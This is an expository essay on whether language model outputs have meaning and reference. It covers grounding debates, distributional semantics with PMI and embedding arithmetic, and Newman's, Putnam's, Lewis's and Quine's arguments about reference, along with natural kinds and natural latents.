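An output is sound if every proposition the user takes from it is one that an ideal reader could have drawn from reliable sources. If the sources support only "snow is white" and "snow is frozen water", an output that amounts to "snow is white" is sound, but one that adds "snow is salty" contains a hallucination.

On this definition, a hallucination can be true by accident, and a sound answer can be false if the sources are wrong. The formula therefore measures whether a claim is supported by what people have written, not whether its words refer to anything.

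The diagram represents grounding with a separate arrow that runs directly from people to the world and stands for perception and interaction. The model's route has no such arrow, and Floridi and colleagues conclude that its apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and practice. They say the arrow plays a mainly conceptual role, and their analysis of hallucination doesn't use it. In the diagram, it is also the user who interprets the output. Someone who thinks a model's internal states have content of their own would draw the diagram differently, so the mathematics expresses the conclusion about grounding without supporting it.

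Harnad describes the same situation as cheating, and even Gubelmann would agree that the meaning of the model's words comes from the people who speak the language. But Gubelmann thinks that words with an established use need nothing more, while Harnad thinks the meaning stays with the people, as do Floridi and colleagues. Words clearly keep their reference when a machine only copies them, since a photocopied letter is still about the person it names. The disagreement depends largely on whether words also keep their reference when a machine learns them from text and puts them into new sentences.

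### A map of the positions

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the dispute into five standard positions and defends a sixth. The positions differ on whether models capture the inferential roles of words, whether the models' words also refer, and where the reference comes from.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | – |
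| 2 | yes | no | – |
| 3 | yes | yes | the structure of the model's internal states |
| 4 | yes | yes | causal chains linking the model to people and their use of words |
| 5 | yes | chatbots only | feedback from people |
| 6 | yes | yes | both internal structure and causal chains |

Søgaard assigns position 1 to Searle and to Bender and Koller, and position 5 to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Position 5 is a little too strict for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who treat models with human feedback as the clearest case but not the only possible one.

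Position 1 is hard to maintain. Language models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to guess, and guessing well requires some grasp of how words relate, for example that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Søgaard suspects that defenders of position 1 would accept position 2 if pressed. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, goes further and denies that there is a sharp gap between syntax and semantics. Even a program that follows rules mechanically has to identify each symbol, and Havlík counts this as minimal semantic content. That seems to stretch the word "semantic", because Searle can identify every character that comes into his room and still not know what any of them stands for.

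Søgaard argues that a model's internal structure can be a source of reference, and cites evidence that its vectors are arranged much like those that other systems have learned independently. The resemblance is close enough for researchers to extract bilingual dictionaries without any translations. But Søgaard claims only that this supports *weak* reference, which links words to some representation of the world and not to the world itself. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, weak reference does not solve the grounding problem, because it still connects representations only to other representations.

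Søgaard finds causal chains alone too permissive, because even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the right connection to human writers. Two models could also learn from the same text, starting from different random numbers, and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their causal histories would match, yet the first would seem to understand the language better. This is a good reason to think that understanding depends on what a model has learned, but a weaker reason to think that reference does, since reference can come with very little knowledge, as with the toddler who says "moon".

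Søgaard therefore combines the two sources and suggests that each suits different words. Internal structure may fix what colour words refer to, because each colour has its place among the others, while a proper name depends more on a chain of speakers going back to whoever first gave it.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a pretrained model so good at conversation that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. On that view, the chatbot's words refer and the pretrained model's don't, even though the two are identical. If people share copies of both online, some copies will refer and others won't, although nobody could tell them apart by examining them. Søgaard finds this absurd. It is odd, but a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money either, because it didn't come from the mint. Anyone who thinks that reference depends partly on history has to allow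 for such differences, including Søgaard, who thinks the reference of names does.

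## How much meaning can be learned from which words occur together?

Only one of the six positions on Søgaard's map denies that language models learn how words relate to one another. Models can learn this from text because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists noticed this pattern in the 1950s and now call it the *distributional hypothesis*.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the word "ongchoi" to show how meaning can be inferred from surrounding words. Suppose a reader who has never seen the word comes across sentences in which ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, is superb over rice, and has leaves that go with salty sauces. If the reader has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, they can correctly guess that ongchoi (water spinach) is another leafy green.

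The linguist Zellig Harris set out the hypothesis in 1954, proposing that the more two words' contexts differ, the more their meanings differ. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. The best-known slogan comes from Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" His example was "ass", which often turned up in phrases like "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass".

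Textbooks usually cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show that the two linguists disagreed about what counts as context. Harris studied patterns within language. Firth thought a word's usual neighbours gave only part of its meaning, and he wanted linguists to record who was speaking, what they were doing and which objects were around them. A model that learns from text gets context mainly in Harris's sense. Firth's slogan is therefore weak support for the view that text contains everything about meaning, since he didn't believe that himself.

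### Pointwise mutual information

To make use of the hypothesis, a program needs to measure how strongly two words go together. Raw counts are misleading, because "the" occurs near almost every word. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose someone cuts a text into 1,000 windows of a few words each. "Dog" occurs in 50 of them, "barks" in 20, and both words in 10. If the words occurred independently, they would share 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of the windows, or one window. They actually share ten times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and each extra bit doubles the ratio of actual to expected shared windows.

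The textbook chapter *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* gives some real counts from Wikipedia, showing how often each word on the left occurs near each word along the top:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

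"Information" and "data" occur together more often than any other pair. But if the words in these pairs were the only ones in the language, "information" and "data" would occur together about 3,730 times by chance. They occur together only slightly more often than that, so their PMI is 0.09 bits. "Cherry" and "pie" occur together 442 times, which is about 21 times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is 4.4 bits.

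PMI is unreliable for rare words. If two words each occur once in the 1,000 windows, and both are in the same window, their PMI is almost 10 bits, far higher than for "dog" and "barks". Negative values are also unreliable, because it takes an enormous amount of text to establish that two rare words occur together less often than chance would predict. Programs therefore often replace negative values with zero.

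### From a table to an embedding

Each row of the table is already a simple embedding. "Cherry" is the list (2, 8, 9, 442, 25), or the matching list of PMI values, and a full table would have a column for every word in the vocabulary. To compare two words, programs usually treat their lists as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the *dot product*, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Dividing by it stops common words from looking similar to everything just because their numbers are large. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Using only the raw counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information" but 0.018 for "cherry"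 and "information".

"Dog" and "barks" have a high PMI because they often occur together. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" might never occur in the same sentence, so their PMI can be low, but their embeddings have a high cosine similarity because the two words occur with the same *other* words.

Full rows have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Comparing them directly also ignores any relation between columns, so a word that often occurs near "car" doesn't count as similar to one that often occurs near "automobile". Programs therefore compress each row into a few hundred numbers. One standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the shorter lists that best reproduce the original table.

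Word2vec, a program from 2013, gets a similar result without making a table. It gives every word two random embeddings, one for when it is the word under study and one for when it is a neighbour. On reaching "tablespoon of apricot jam", it moves the embedding of "apricot" closer to that of its neighbour "jam" and away from those of a few words picked at random, such as "Tolstoy". Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the best possible solution for this training is

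w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where w is the embedding of a word, c is that of a neighbour, and k is the number of random words for each real neighbour. Word2vec is thus compressing a PMI table, although nobody programmed it to calculate PMI. The equation holds exactly only if the embeddings have enough dimensions. With a few hundred, the match is approximate, and training gives priority to frequent pairs.

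Embeddings like these also record how words compare on specific features, such as size. The McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* describes a 2022 study by Gabriel Grand, Idan Blank and colleagues, who drew a line through the space from "small" to "large" and checked where the names of animals fell along it. They did the same for other scales, such as danger and wetness, and compared the results with people's ratings. Across more than 50 combinations of a category and a scale, the order of words in the embeddings was similar to people's. For example, dolphins and tigers were close in size but far apart in danger.

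Another well-known result is that subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a list of numbers close to the embedding of "queen". According to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), this works even after researchers remove from the text every word pair involved in the analogy, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The paper explains this with a mathematical model that treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, each of which affects which other words it occurs with. In this model, "king" differs from "man" in the same way as "queen" differs from "woman", even if the words never occur together. Co-occurrence also reflects broader categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that words occur together less, on average,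 the further apart they are in WordNet's hierarchy of concepts.

But these methods are poor at distinguishing the different ways words can be related. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, report that older models do much worse on a test that distinguishes similar words, like "car" and "automobile", from merely related ones, like "car" and "street". The results also depend on how many surrounding words are counted. With two words on each side, the closest words to "Hogwarts", Harry Potter's school, are the names of other fictional schools. With five, they include "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". In an analysis of speech to young children, "playdough" was grouped with foods, presumably because children often try to eat it.

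### What a transformer adds

Word2vec gives "ape" the same embedding in "the ape is eating the banana" and "the fighter went ape mode", whereas a language model adjusts it to the surrounding text. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, explain how a transformer, the kind of network behind most current models, does this. To update the embedding of "ape", the network applies learned transformations to the embeddings in the sentence, then takes dot products to compare "ape" with the other words. It converts the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The new embedding of "ape" is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the sentence, so "banana" can affect it in one sentence and "fighter" in the other. The network does this many times in parallel in every layer.

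Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a transformer is still fundamentally a distributional model. They are right about where a pretrained model gets its information, but predicting text takes more than knowing which words occur together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but only the first is likely to be followed by the man going to the hospital. Levy and Goldberg's proof applies to word2vec, so it doesn't show that a language model is just a compressed PMI table.

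### Meaning without reference

None of this shows that an embedding captures meaning rather than a useful trace of it. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning consists mostly of relations between concepts. Bender and Koller had imagined an octopus that learned how people use the word "coconut" but couldn't have picked one out. Piantadosi and Hill reply that this argument depends on reference being the key to meaning, and that many meaningful expressions don't refer to anything.

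Some of their examples are abstract, such as "justice" and "wit". Others describe things that don't exist, like an aphid-sized accordion, or that couldn't exist, like a perpetual motion machine. San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Even when a word refers to something, the referent may not explain its meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are both names for Venus, but people once used them without knowing that both referred to the same object.

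Piantadosi and Hill also discuss postage stamps. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has thought of all these possibilities in advance, so they conclude that the things the term refers to can't determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. This explains why, when credit cards appeared, everyone knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

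The theory behind this is *conceptual role theory*, the view that a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. It resembles the idea of inferential role, but covers the internal states of a mind or a model as well as words. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation *f = ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can say little about what force ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

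These cases show that a term can be meaningful without referring to anything, but not that a whole language could be. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" much as they understand Harnad's "zebra", because they already have words for aphids and accordions, and those words do refer. The stamp example has a similar limit, since paying and delivering are things people do in the world. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. That is a good answer to the claim that language models have no meaning at all, but it leaves the grounding problem in place for words like "horse", where reference clearly matters.

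The argument also works only if text can reveal conceptual roles. Piantadosi and Hill think it can, because people's concepts produced the text, just as gravity produces the moon's movements, from which astronomers can infer a theory of gravity. They also cite a mathematical result that the shape of a system with many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a series of measurements of just one. Their other example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never received data on zinc ions, but it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. These examples don't prove that text contains enough information about our concepts, but they suggest that intuition is a bad guide to how much can be recovered from it.

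Words that occur in similar contexts can still have different conceptual roles. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same sentences, about coffee or the weather, so simple embeddings tend to place them close together. But knowing their roles includes knowing that a cup of coffee can't be both at once. A language model has to distinguish them to sensibly continue a story about someone burning their tongue. Piantadosi and Hill therefore say that finding out which meanings a network has requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training text and design can't settle the question. They also suggest that the right relations would make it possible to work out what a word refers to, which is a much stronger claim.

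### Does every new text change every meaning?

*Holism* is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all or many other words. A standard objection, pressed by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, is that changing one relation changes every meaning that depends on it, directly or indirectly. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary and beliefs, so they would never mean the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they communicate. The objection seems to apply to embeddings, because each new text changes the counts, and even a small change can affect the whole table.

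Grindrod and colleagues reply that the numbers in an embedding don't matter by themselves. Rotating the entire space would give every word new coordinates but keep the distances between words the same. So they distinguish *absolute* instability, where words change position, from *differential* instability, where words move relative to one another. Only differential instability could be a problem for communication.

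To see how much of it there is, they built embeddings from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words) by counting how often words occur within ten places of each other. They then added an Ernest Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words and rebuilt the embeddings. In a larger test, they trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, then added the 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

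| Word | How often it occurs | Closest words after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 times in Stein, 3 in Hemingway | the same nine, in the same order |
| glass | twice in Stein, 5 times in Hemingway | nine new ones |
| can | very common in Wikipedia | the same ten, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 times in Wikipedia, 662 in the encyclopedia | three new ones out of ten |

All the similarity scores for "know" changed, but only slightly. Its cosine with "understand", for example, rose from 0.9523 to 0.9528. The words closest to "glass" changed completely, from words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words like "saucer" and "waiter", because Hemingway's story takes place in a café. Grindrod and colleagues see such changes as an advantage, since a theory of meaning ought to allow for words whose use has changed. They also expect embeddings to become more stable as the amount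 of text grows, because the positions of common words stabilize and keep those of rarer words stable too. "Atomism" fits this well: it kept seven of its ten closest words even though the encyclopedia used it more than 70 times as often as Wikipedia had.

The test covers only four words in detail, and word2vec starts from random numbers, so some of the movement could be due to chance. Still, the test refutes the idea that a small addition must disrupt everything. It doesn't show whether a word's closest neighbours are its meaning, a question Grindrod and colleagues deliberately set aside.

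A critic could also ask how similar two people's meanings have to be before they understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues answer that communication succeeds to a greater or lesser degree, and people only notice the failures that make a difference, such as when you ask if I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I don't like. Alternatively, they suggest there may be a threshold, but finding it would require observing when people complain of being misunderstood. Both answers seem reasonable, and people who define words by what they refer to need a similar answer, since speakers often disagree about borderline cases.

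### The distributional paradox

The success of these methods is puzzling if meaning depends on the senses. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe a "distributional paradox" in which models without any sensorimotor grounding match many facts about how people handle meaning, but can't account for how people use words to refer to things. Someone who knew only word2vec's embeddings would be like Harnad's learner with the dictionary, going from "cat" to "cats" to "felines" and back. Yet the same kind of method gives similarity scores close to people's. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on counts of words in documents, got 64.4% on synonym questions from an English test, about the same as non-native speakers applying to university.

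Contreras Kallens and Christiansen think the paradox comes from treating a model of a language as a model of a mind. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that referring is something people do with words, while the meaning of a word is more like general directions for using it. Speakers share these directions, and text records them. What happens in a person who uses the word also depends on their senses, memories and mood, which a distributional model leaves out. Similarly, a theory of aerodynamics can be correct without describing how any particular aeroplane works.

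They also explain why text should contain so much information about properties like size and danger. Languages evolve as people learn and use them, and those people have bodies and live among animals and objects. Over generations, patterns of use come to reflect this experience, so language becomes partly "grounded by proxy". If that is right, Grand and Blank's results show how much of this experience people have put into their language, and a model could reproduce all of that information without referring to any actual animal or object.

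The analogy with aerodynamics fits a table of word2vec embeddings better than it fits a chatbot, because a chatbot produces new sentences and uses them in conversation, whereas a theory of flight doesn't fly. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen accept that language models use the shared patterns, but deny that this makes them cognitive agents. On Strawson's view, however, referring is one of the things people do with those patterns, so we need a further argument to show that a system that uses them so well never refers to anything.

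## Can relations between words settle what the words refer to?

Piantadosi and Hill suggest that one could work out what a word refers to from the right relations between concepts. The main objection to this idea comes from Newman's (1928) reply to Bertrand Russell, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Russell had argued that people can know the structure of the world beyond their own experience but nothing else about it, much as a blind person could learn the layout of a painting from a description. Newman replied that if Russell was right, people know almost nothing about that world.

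### Newman's objection

In Newman's argument, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off one-to-one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if you draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people.

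Now suppose we know only that *some* relation connects one of four objects to each of the other three. The objects could be a spoon, a cloud, a shoe and the Eiffel Tower, because we can stipulate a relation that holds between the spoon and each of the other objects, and between no other pairs. We can do this for any structure. If a pattern has n points, we can pair its points with any n objects and call two objects related whenever their points are connected. So when we learn that some relation or other gives a collection a certain structure, we learn only how many members the collection has.

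The spoon's relation seems artificial, since it is just a list of pairs. Newman considers counting only real relations, but these are nearly as easy to find. If someone names the spoon *a* and the other objects α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" connects the spoon to exactly the other three. Counting only important relations doesn't help either, because someone who knows only which things a relation connects can't tell whether it is important. Newman concludes that structure is informative only if we already know which relation it belongs to. A map of the London Underground helps passengers because they know that its lines stand for train services.

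A language model's embeddings place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "truck", but any large enough set of objects has some relation with the same pattern. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of this objection. On the first, knowing a structure amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, knowing a structure is far from trivial, but it leaves open which objects have that structure. Even the second, milder reading is a problem for grounding, because what a word refers to depends on which objects those are.

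### Putnam's permutation argument

Newman was writing about knowledge, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about reference some fifty years later. One version starts with the ordinary interpretation of a language and scrambles it. Suppose the world contains only a dog called Rex, a cat called Tom, and a truck. Replace Rex with the truck, the truck with Tom, and Tom with Rex, wherever they occur in the interpretation:

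| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Scrambled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | the truck |
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "barks" | applies to Rex | applies to the truck |
| "is an animal" | applies to Rex and Tom | applies to the truck and Rex |
| "chases" | Rex chases Tom | holds between the truck and Rex |

"Rex barks" is true on the ordinary interpretation. It is also true on the scrambled one, because "Rex" now refers to the truck and "barks" now applies to the truck. "Tom barks" is false on both. In general, if π is the replacement, a is what a name refers to, and F is the set of things a predicate applies to, then

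π(a) ∈ π(F) if and only if a ∈ F

where π(F) is the set we get by replacing every member of F. Longer sentences made from these parts also keep their truth values, so even a complete list of the true sentences wouldn't tell a reader which interpretation was right.

The sentence "barking is a noise dogs make" doesn't rule out "barks" applying to a silent truck. The scrambling also changes what "noise" and "dog" apply to, so the sentence remains true. Putnam thought the same would happen to any theory of what fixes reference, because the theory consists of more sentences that need an interpretation.

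Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that this confuses a condition with a statement of it. Suppose that a word refers only to things with a certain connection to its users. The things must actually have that connection, and the truth of some sentence about it isn't enough. Training a language model on a philosophy book about reference therefore couldn't fix what its words refer to. But facts about dogs, or about how the word "dog" got into the training text, might fix what "dog" refers to even if no text mentioned those facts.

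Lewis also explains that we normally avoid the problem by defining new words with words that already refer. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, just as Harnad's "zebra" is defined using "horse" and "stripes". The problem arises when we try to define every word this way at once, which Lewis calls *global descriptivism*. There are then no old words to rely on, and almost any world with enough things in it can make almost any consistent theory true. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating this argument. A language model that learns all its words from text seems to be in this position, unless something besides the text limits what the words could refer to.

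### What uneven similarities can settle

Both arguments are free to choose whatever relations they need. Structure can do much more once the relation is fixed. Suppose we already know how similar three kinds of thing are: 0.9 for dogs and wolves, 0.4 for dogs and trucks, and 0.2 for wolves and trucks. A text in an unknown language contains the words A, B and C, whose embeddings have similarities of 0.9 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. There are six ways to match the words to the things:

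| A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf | truck | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| dog | truck | wolf | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| wolf | dog | truck | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| wolf | truck | dog | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| truck | dog | wolf | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| truck | wolf | dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Only the match in the top row preserves all three similarities, so we can translate the words without anyone pointing at a dog. This works because the three similarities are all different. If dogs and wolves both had a similarity of 0.2 to trucks, and the words had the same pattern, we could swap "dog" and "wolf" without changing any of the values. We would then need other information to break the tie, such as the meaning of one of the two words.

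With more words, exact ties become unlikely. Ten words have 3,628,800 possible matches, but the right one has to reproduce 45 similarities. Measurement error can still make a wrong match fit best. If the text gave 0.25 for A and C and 0.3 for B and C, the closest match would swap the dog and the wolf. Researchers have measured how well the structure of real text matches that of images, but a good match would not answer Newman's question of why these similarities are the ones that count.

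The example depends on dogs and wolves being objectively more alike than wolves and trucks. In most respects they are, but a grey wolf has the same colour as a grey truck, and Newman's trick can produce a measure on which wolves and trucks score 0.9. The example also depends on dogs, wolves and trucks being the only candidates for what the words refer to. If anything can be a candidate, the embeddings themselves are a perfect match, because they have exactly the right similarities to each other. "Dog" would then refer to a list of numbers. Newman quotes a similar case from Russell, who notes that the points of geometry could be their coordinates. Russell accepts this as a legitimate interpretation of geometry, but not as the important one.

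Even a unique match might not amount to reference. If a distant planet had animals just like dogs and wolves, and vehicles just like trucks, our words would match the things there as well as they match the things here. But nobody would think that "dog" had referred to the animals on that planet all along. A match gives an interpreter a good reason to translate a word in a certain way, but it does not by itself explain why the word was about dogs before anyone interpreted it.

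### Natural kinds as clusters of properties

Perhaps the world makes some similarities count for more than others. If so, the best place to look for those similarities is in natural kinds, which are categories that let people learn about some members by studying others. Philosophers used to explain natural kinds by their essences, such as the molecular structure of water. But biological species don't seem to have essences, because their members vary and no property seems to belong to every member of a species and to nothing else.

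The philosopher Richard Boyd suggested that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*, which Slater (2015) explains in *Natural Kindness* as groups of properties that often occur together because some mechanism causes them to. For example, dogs tend to have fur, bark, wag their tails and eat meat because they inherit similar genes and grow up in similar ways. A three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog, since it has enough of the other properties. Things that someone bought on a Tuesday don't form such a cluster, because they have very little else in common.

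Slater argues that Boyd was wrong to require a mechanism. Every up quark has the same mass, charge and spin, but there may be no mechanism holding these together, only a fundamental law. Other kinds have mechanisms that are failing. In some environments, birds with very small or very large beaks do better than birds with medium ones, so natural selection gradually splits the population. Until it splits, its members can share enough properties for an ecologist to make good predictions.

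Slater requires only that the cluster be stable in the right way. He compares its properties to a clique of five friends. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there as well, even if none of them stays long. Similarly, for many selections Fᵢ from a cluster of properties F,

P(x has the cluster F | x has the properties in Fᵢ) is high

and it would have remained high if relevant circumstances had been different. An animal that barks and has fur will probably have most of the other properties of dogs, and this would still be true if it had rained yesterday. "Has the cluster" means having a good many of the properties, not all of them.

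On this account, some measures of similarity really are better than others. If two animals share the properties in a stable cluster, we can use what we know about one to predict what we haven't observed about the other. Newman's invented relations don't support such predictions, because all the related objects have in common is that someone listed them together.

Stable clusters also explain why ordinary text should contain the right pattern. People often write to tell others what to expect or why something happened. A "beware of the dog" sign is useful because readers can infer teeth, barking and a possible bite from the word "dog". A word that meant "dog on a weekday or truck on a weekend" would be useless for this, and no language seems to have one. Words for stable clusters therefore occur with words for what the members do and what people do about them, as "dog" occurs with "growl" and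 "vet". Learning these clusters helps a model predict text.

Text doesn't reflect the world perfectly, since people also write to entertain, sell and flatter. News reports mention shark attacks much more often than sharks that swim past, so a model could easily overestimate how often sharks bite. People also write far more about dogs than about most species of beetle. But these distortions change how strongly words are associated more than they change which clusters of words exist. They make it harder to match words to things, but we still can't choose the relations freely.

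### Why some referents are more eligible

Lewis builds a similar idea into a theory of reference. He thinks only a few of the countless sets of things in the world have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences, and those few are more *eligible* for words to refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things are more eligible than metal things, which are more eligible than green things. All of these are far more eligible than "grue" things, an invented category of things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. On his theory, the right interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making what people say come out true with giving their words eligible referents.

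This theory rules out most of Putnam's scrambled interpretations. If we reassigned the referents of words by shuffling everything in the world at random, "dog" would apply to an assortment of spoons, clouds and trees. People's sentences would be no truer than before, and their words would refer to far less natural categories. The theory also explains how people can be wrong. People who said that whales were fish would be right if "fish" included whales. Excluding whales is slightly less charitable, but it gives the word a more natural category, and on that interpretation they were mistaken.

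Newman had considered and rejected a similar proposal. He thought that calling some relations important would make importance one of the basic qualities of the world, which he found absurd. Lewis replies that physics already claims to discover the world's most basic properties, such as mass and charge. On his view, other properties are more eligible the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to these basic ones. This ranking by length of definition seems to be the weakest part of the theory. Nobody could write out a definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge, while "weighs more than a kilogram" has a short one, yet knowing that something is a cat lets us predict much more about it than knowing that it weighs more than a kilogram. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, defends the proposal against the charge of being ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations.

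Slater's clusters suggest a different ranking, in which a category is more eligible the more we can predict about a thing from knowing it belongs. The category of cats would then rank high even without a definition in terms of physics. But which predictions matter depends partly on who is making them, so eligibility would not be quite as independent of people as Lewis wanted.

Eligibility is a property of the things referred to, not of the speaker, so Lewis's idea does not rule out that a language model's words refer. But the idea only helps choose among interpretations of a language whose words already refer to something. Many philosophers would instead look for the missing condition in the causal chains that connect words to things. Lewis accepts that causes often matter, but prefers to include them in the descriptions speakers associate with a word.

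### Natural latents

AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to make the idea of a natural category mathematically precise. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, they start with how quickly children learn words. Suppose a child's view of a scene consists of a million yes-or-no values. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible scenes, and a word could apply to any set of them. A child who treated every set as a possible meaning would have to hear whether the word applied to each scene, which would take more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Real children often need only a few examples, so they must already have narrowed the possible meanings to a few candidates. And since people who have seen different dogs still understand each other, they must have narrowed the meanings in roughly the same way.

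Wentworth and Lorell propose that the candidates are *natural latents*. A latent is a variable that an observer infers from what they observe, such as the species of an animal. It is natural for a set of parts if it meets two conditions, here written for two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know the latent, one part tells us nothing more about the other.
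- **Redundancy:** Λ ≈ f(X₁) ≈ g(X₂). We can work out the latent from either part.

For example, suppose a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times. The two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. Once we know the coin's bias, the first half doesn't help us predict the second, and either half is enough to estimate the bias to within about four percentage points. The bias is therefore a natural latent. With only two flips, it wouldn't be, because we can't estimate the bias well from a single flip.

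Mediation ensures that a natural latent contains all the information that one part gives about the other, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. Two observers who find natural latents for the same parts must therefore have found the same information, though they may represent it with different names or numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent. Bob's can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given Alice's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and two independent variables can always give the same value only if that value is already fixed. So Alice's latent determines Bob's, and by the same reasoning Bob's determines Alice's.

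Wentworth and Lorell checked this with a well-known dataset of four measurements from each of about 150 irises. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, roughly what three equally common clusters would have. Given an iris's label from one run, only 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained about its label from the other, so the two runs mostly agreed on the clusters.

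This test was small, and its conditions favoured success. The program assumes that the four measurements are independent within each cluster, so the mediation condition held automatically, and nobody checked whether it was true of real irises. The two runs also used the same measurements. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and say that a full theory would have to explain why two observers divide the world into the same features. They are willing to assume that observers agree about which things are near each other in space and time, and hope to build the rest from there. This is another version of Newman's conclusion, since observers need to know at least one relation before they can learn anything else from structure.

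The category of dogs fits the two conditions fairly well. We can recognise a dog from its face, its bark or its DNA, so no single feature is essential. Once we know that an animal is a dog, hearing it bark gives us much less information about whether it has fur. But the features don't become completely independent. Small dogs tend to live longer than large ones, so size still helps predict lifespan. To remove that connection, we would need to know the dog's breed as well. This suggests that categories form a hierarchy with no single correct level, and that a learner needs to work out whether "dog" names the species or just the spaniels they have met so far.

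The result also depends on what counts as a part. A single carbon atom from a dog could just as well have come from a cat, so "dog" isn't a natural latent if the parts are atoms. It is one if the parts are larger and show a face or contain enough DNA.

### "Gavagai"

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might apply to undetached parts of rabbits or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or it might name the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. All of these are present whenever a rabbit is, so nobody can point to one without pointing to the others.

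To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, or how many there are, the linguist must know which native expressions mean "same" and "how many". But the linguist could keep any translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of those expressions. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) describes a maxim that Quine thinks linguists rely on: a short word probably refers to a lasting, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. Quine considers this a practical rule for choosing a translation, and denies that the choice has any objective basis.

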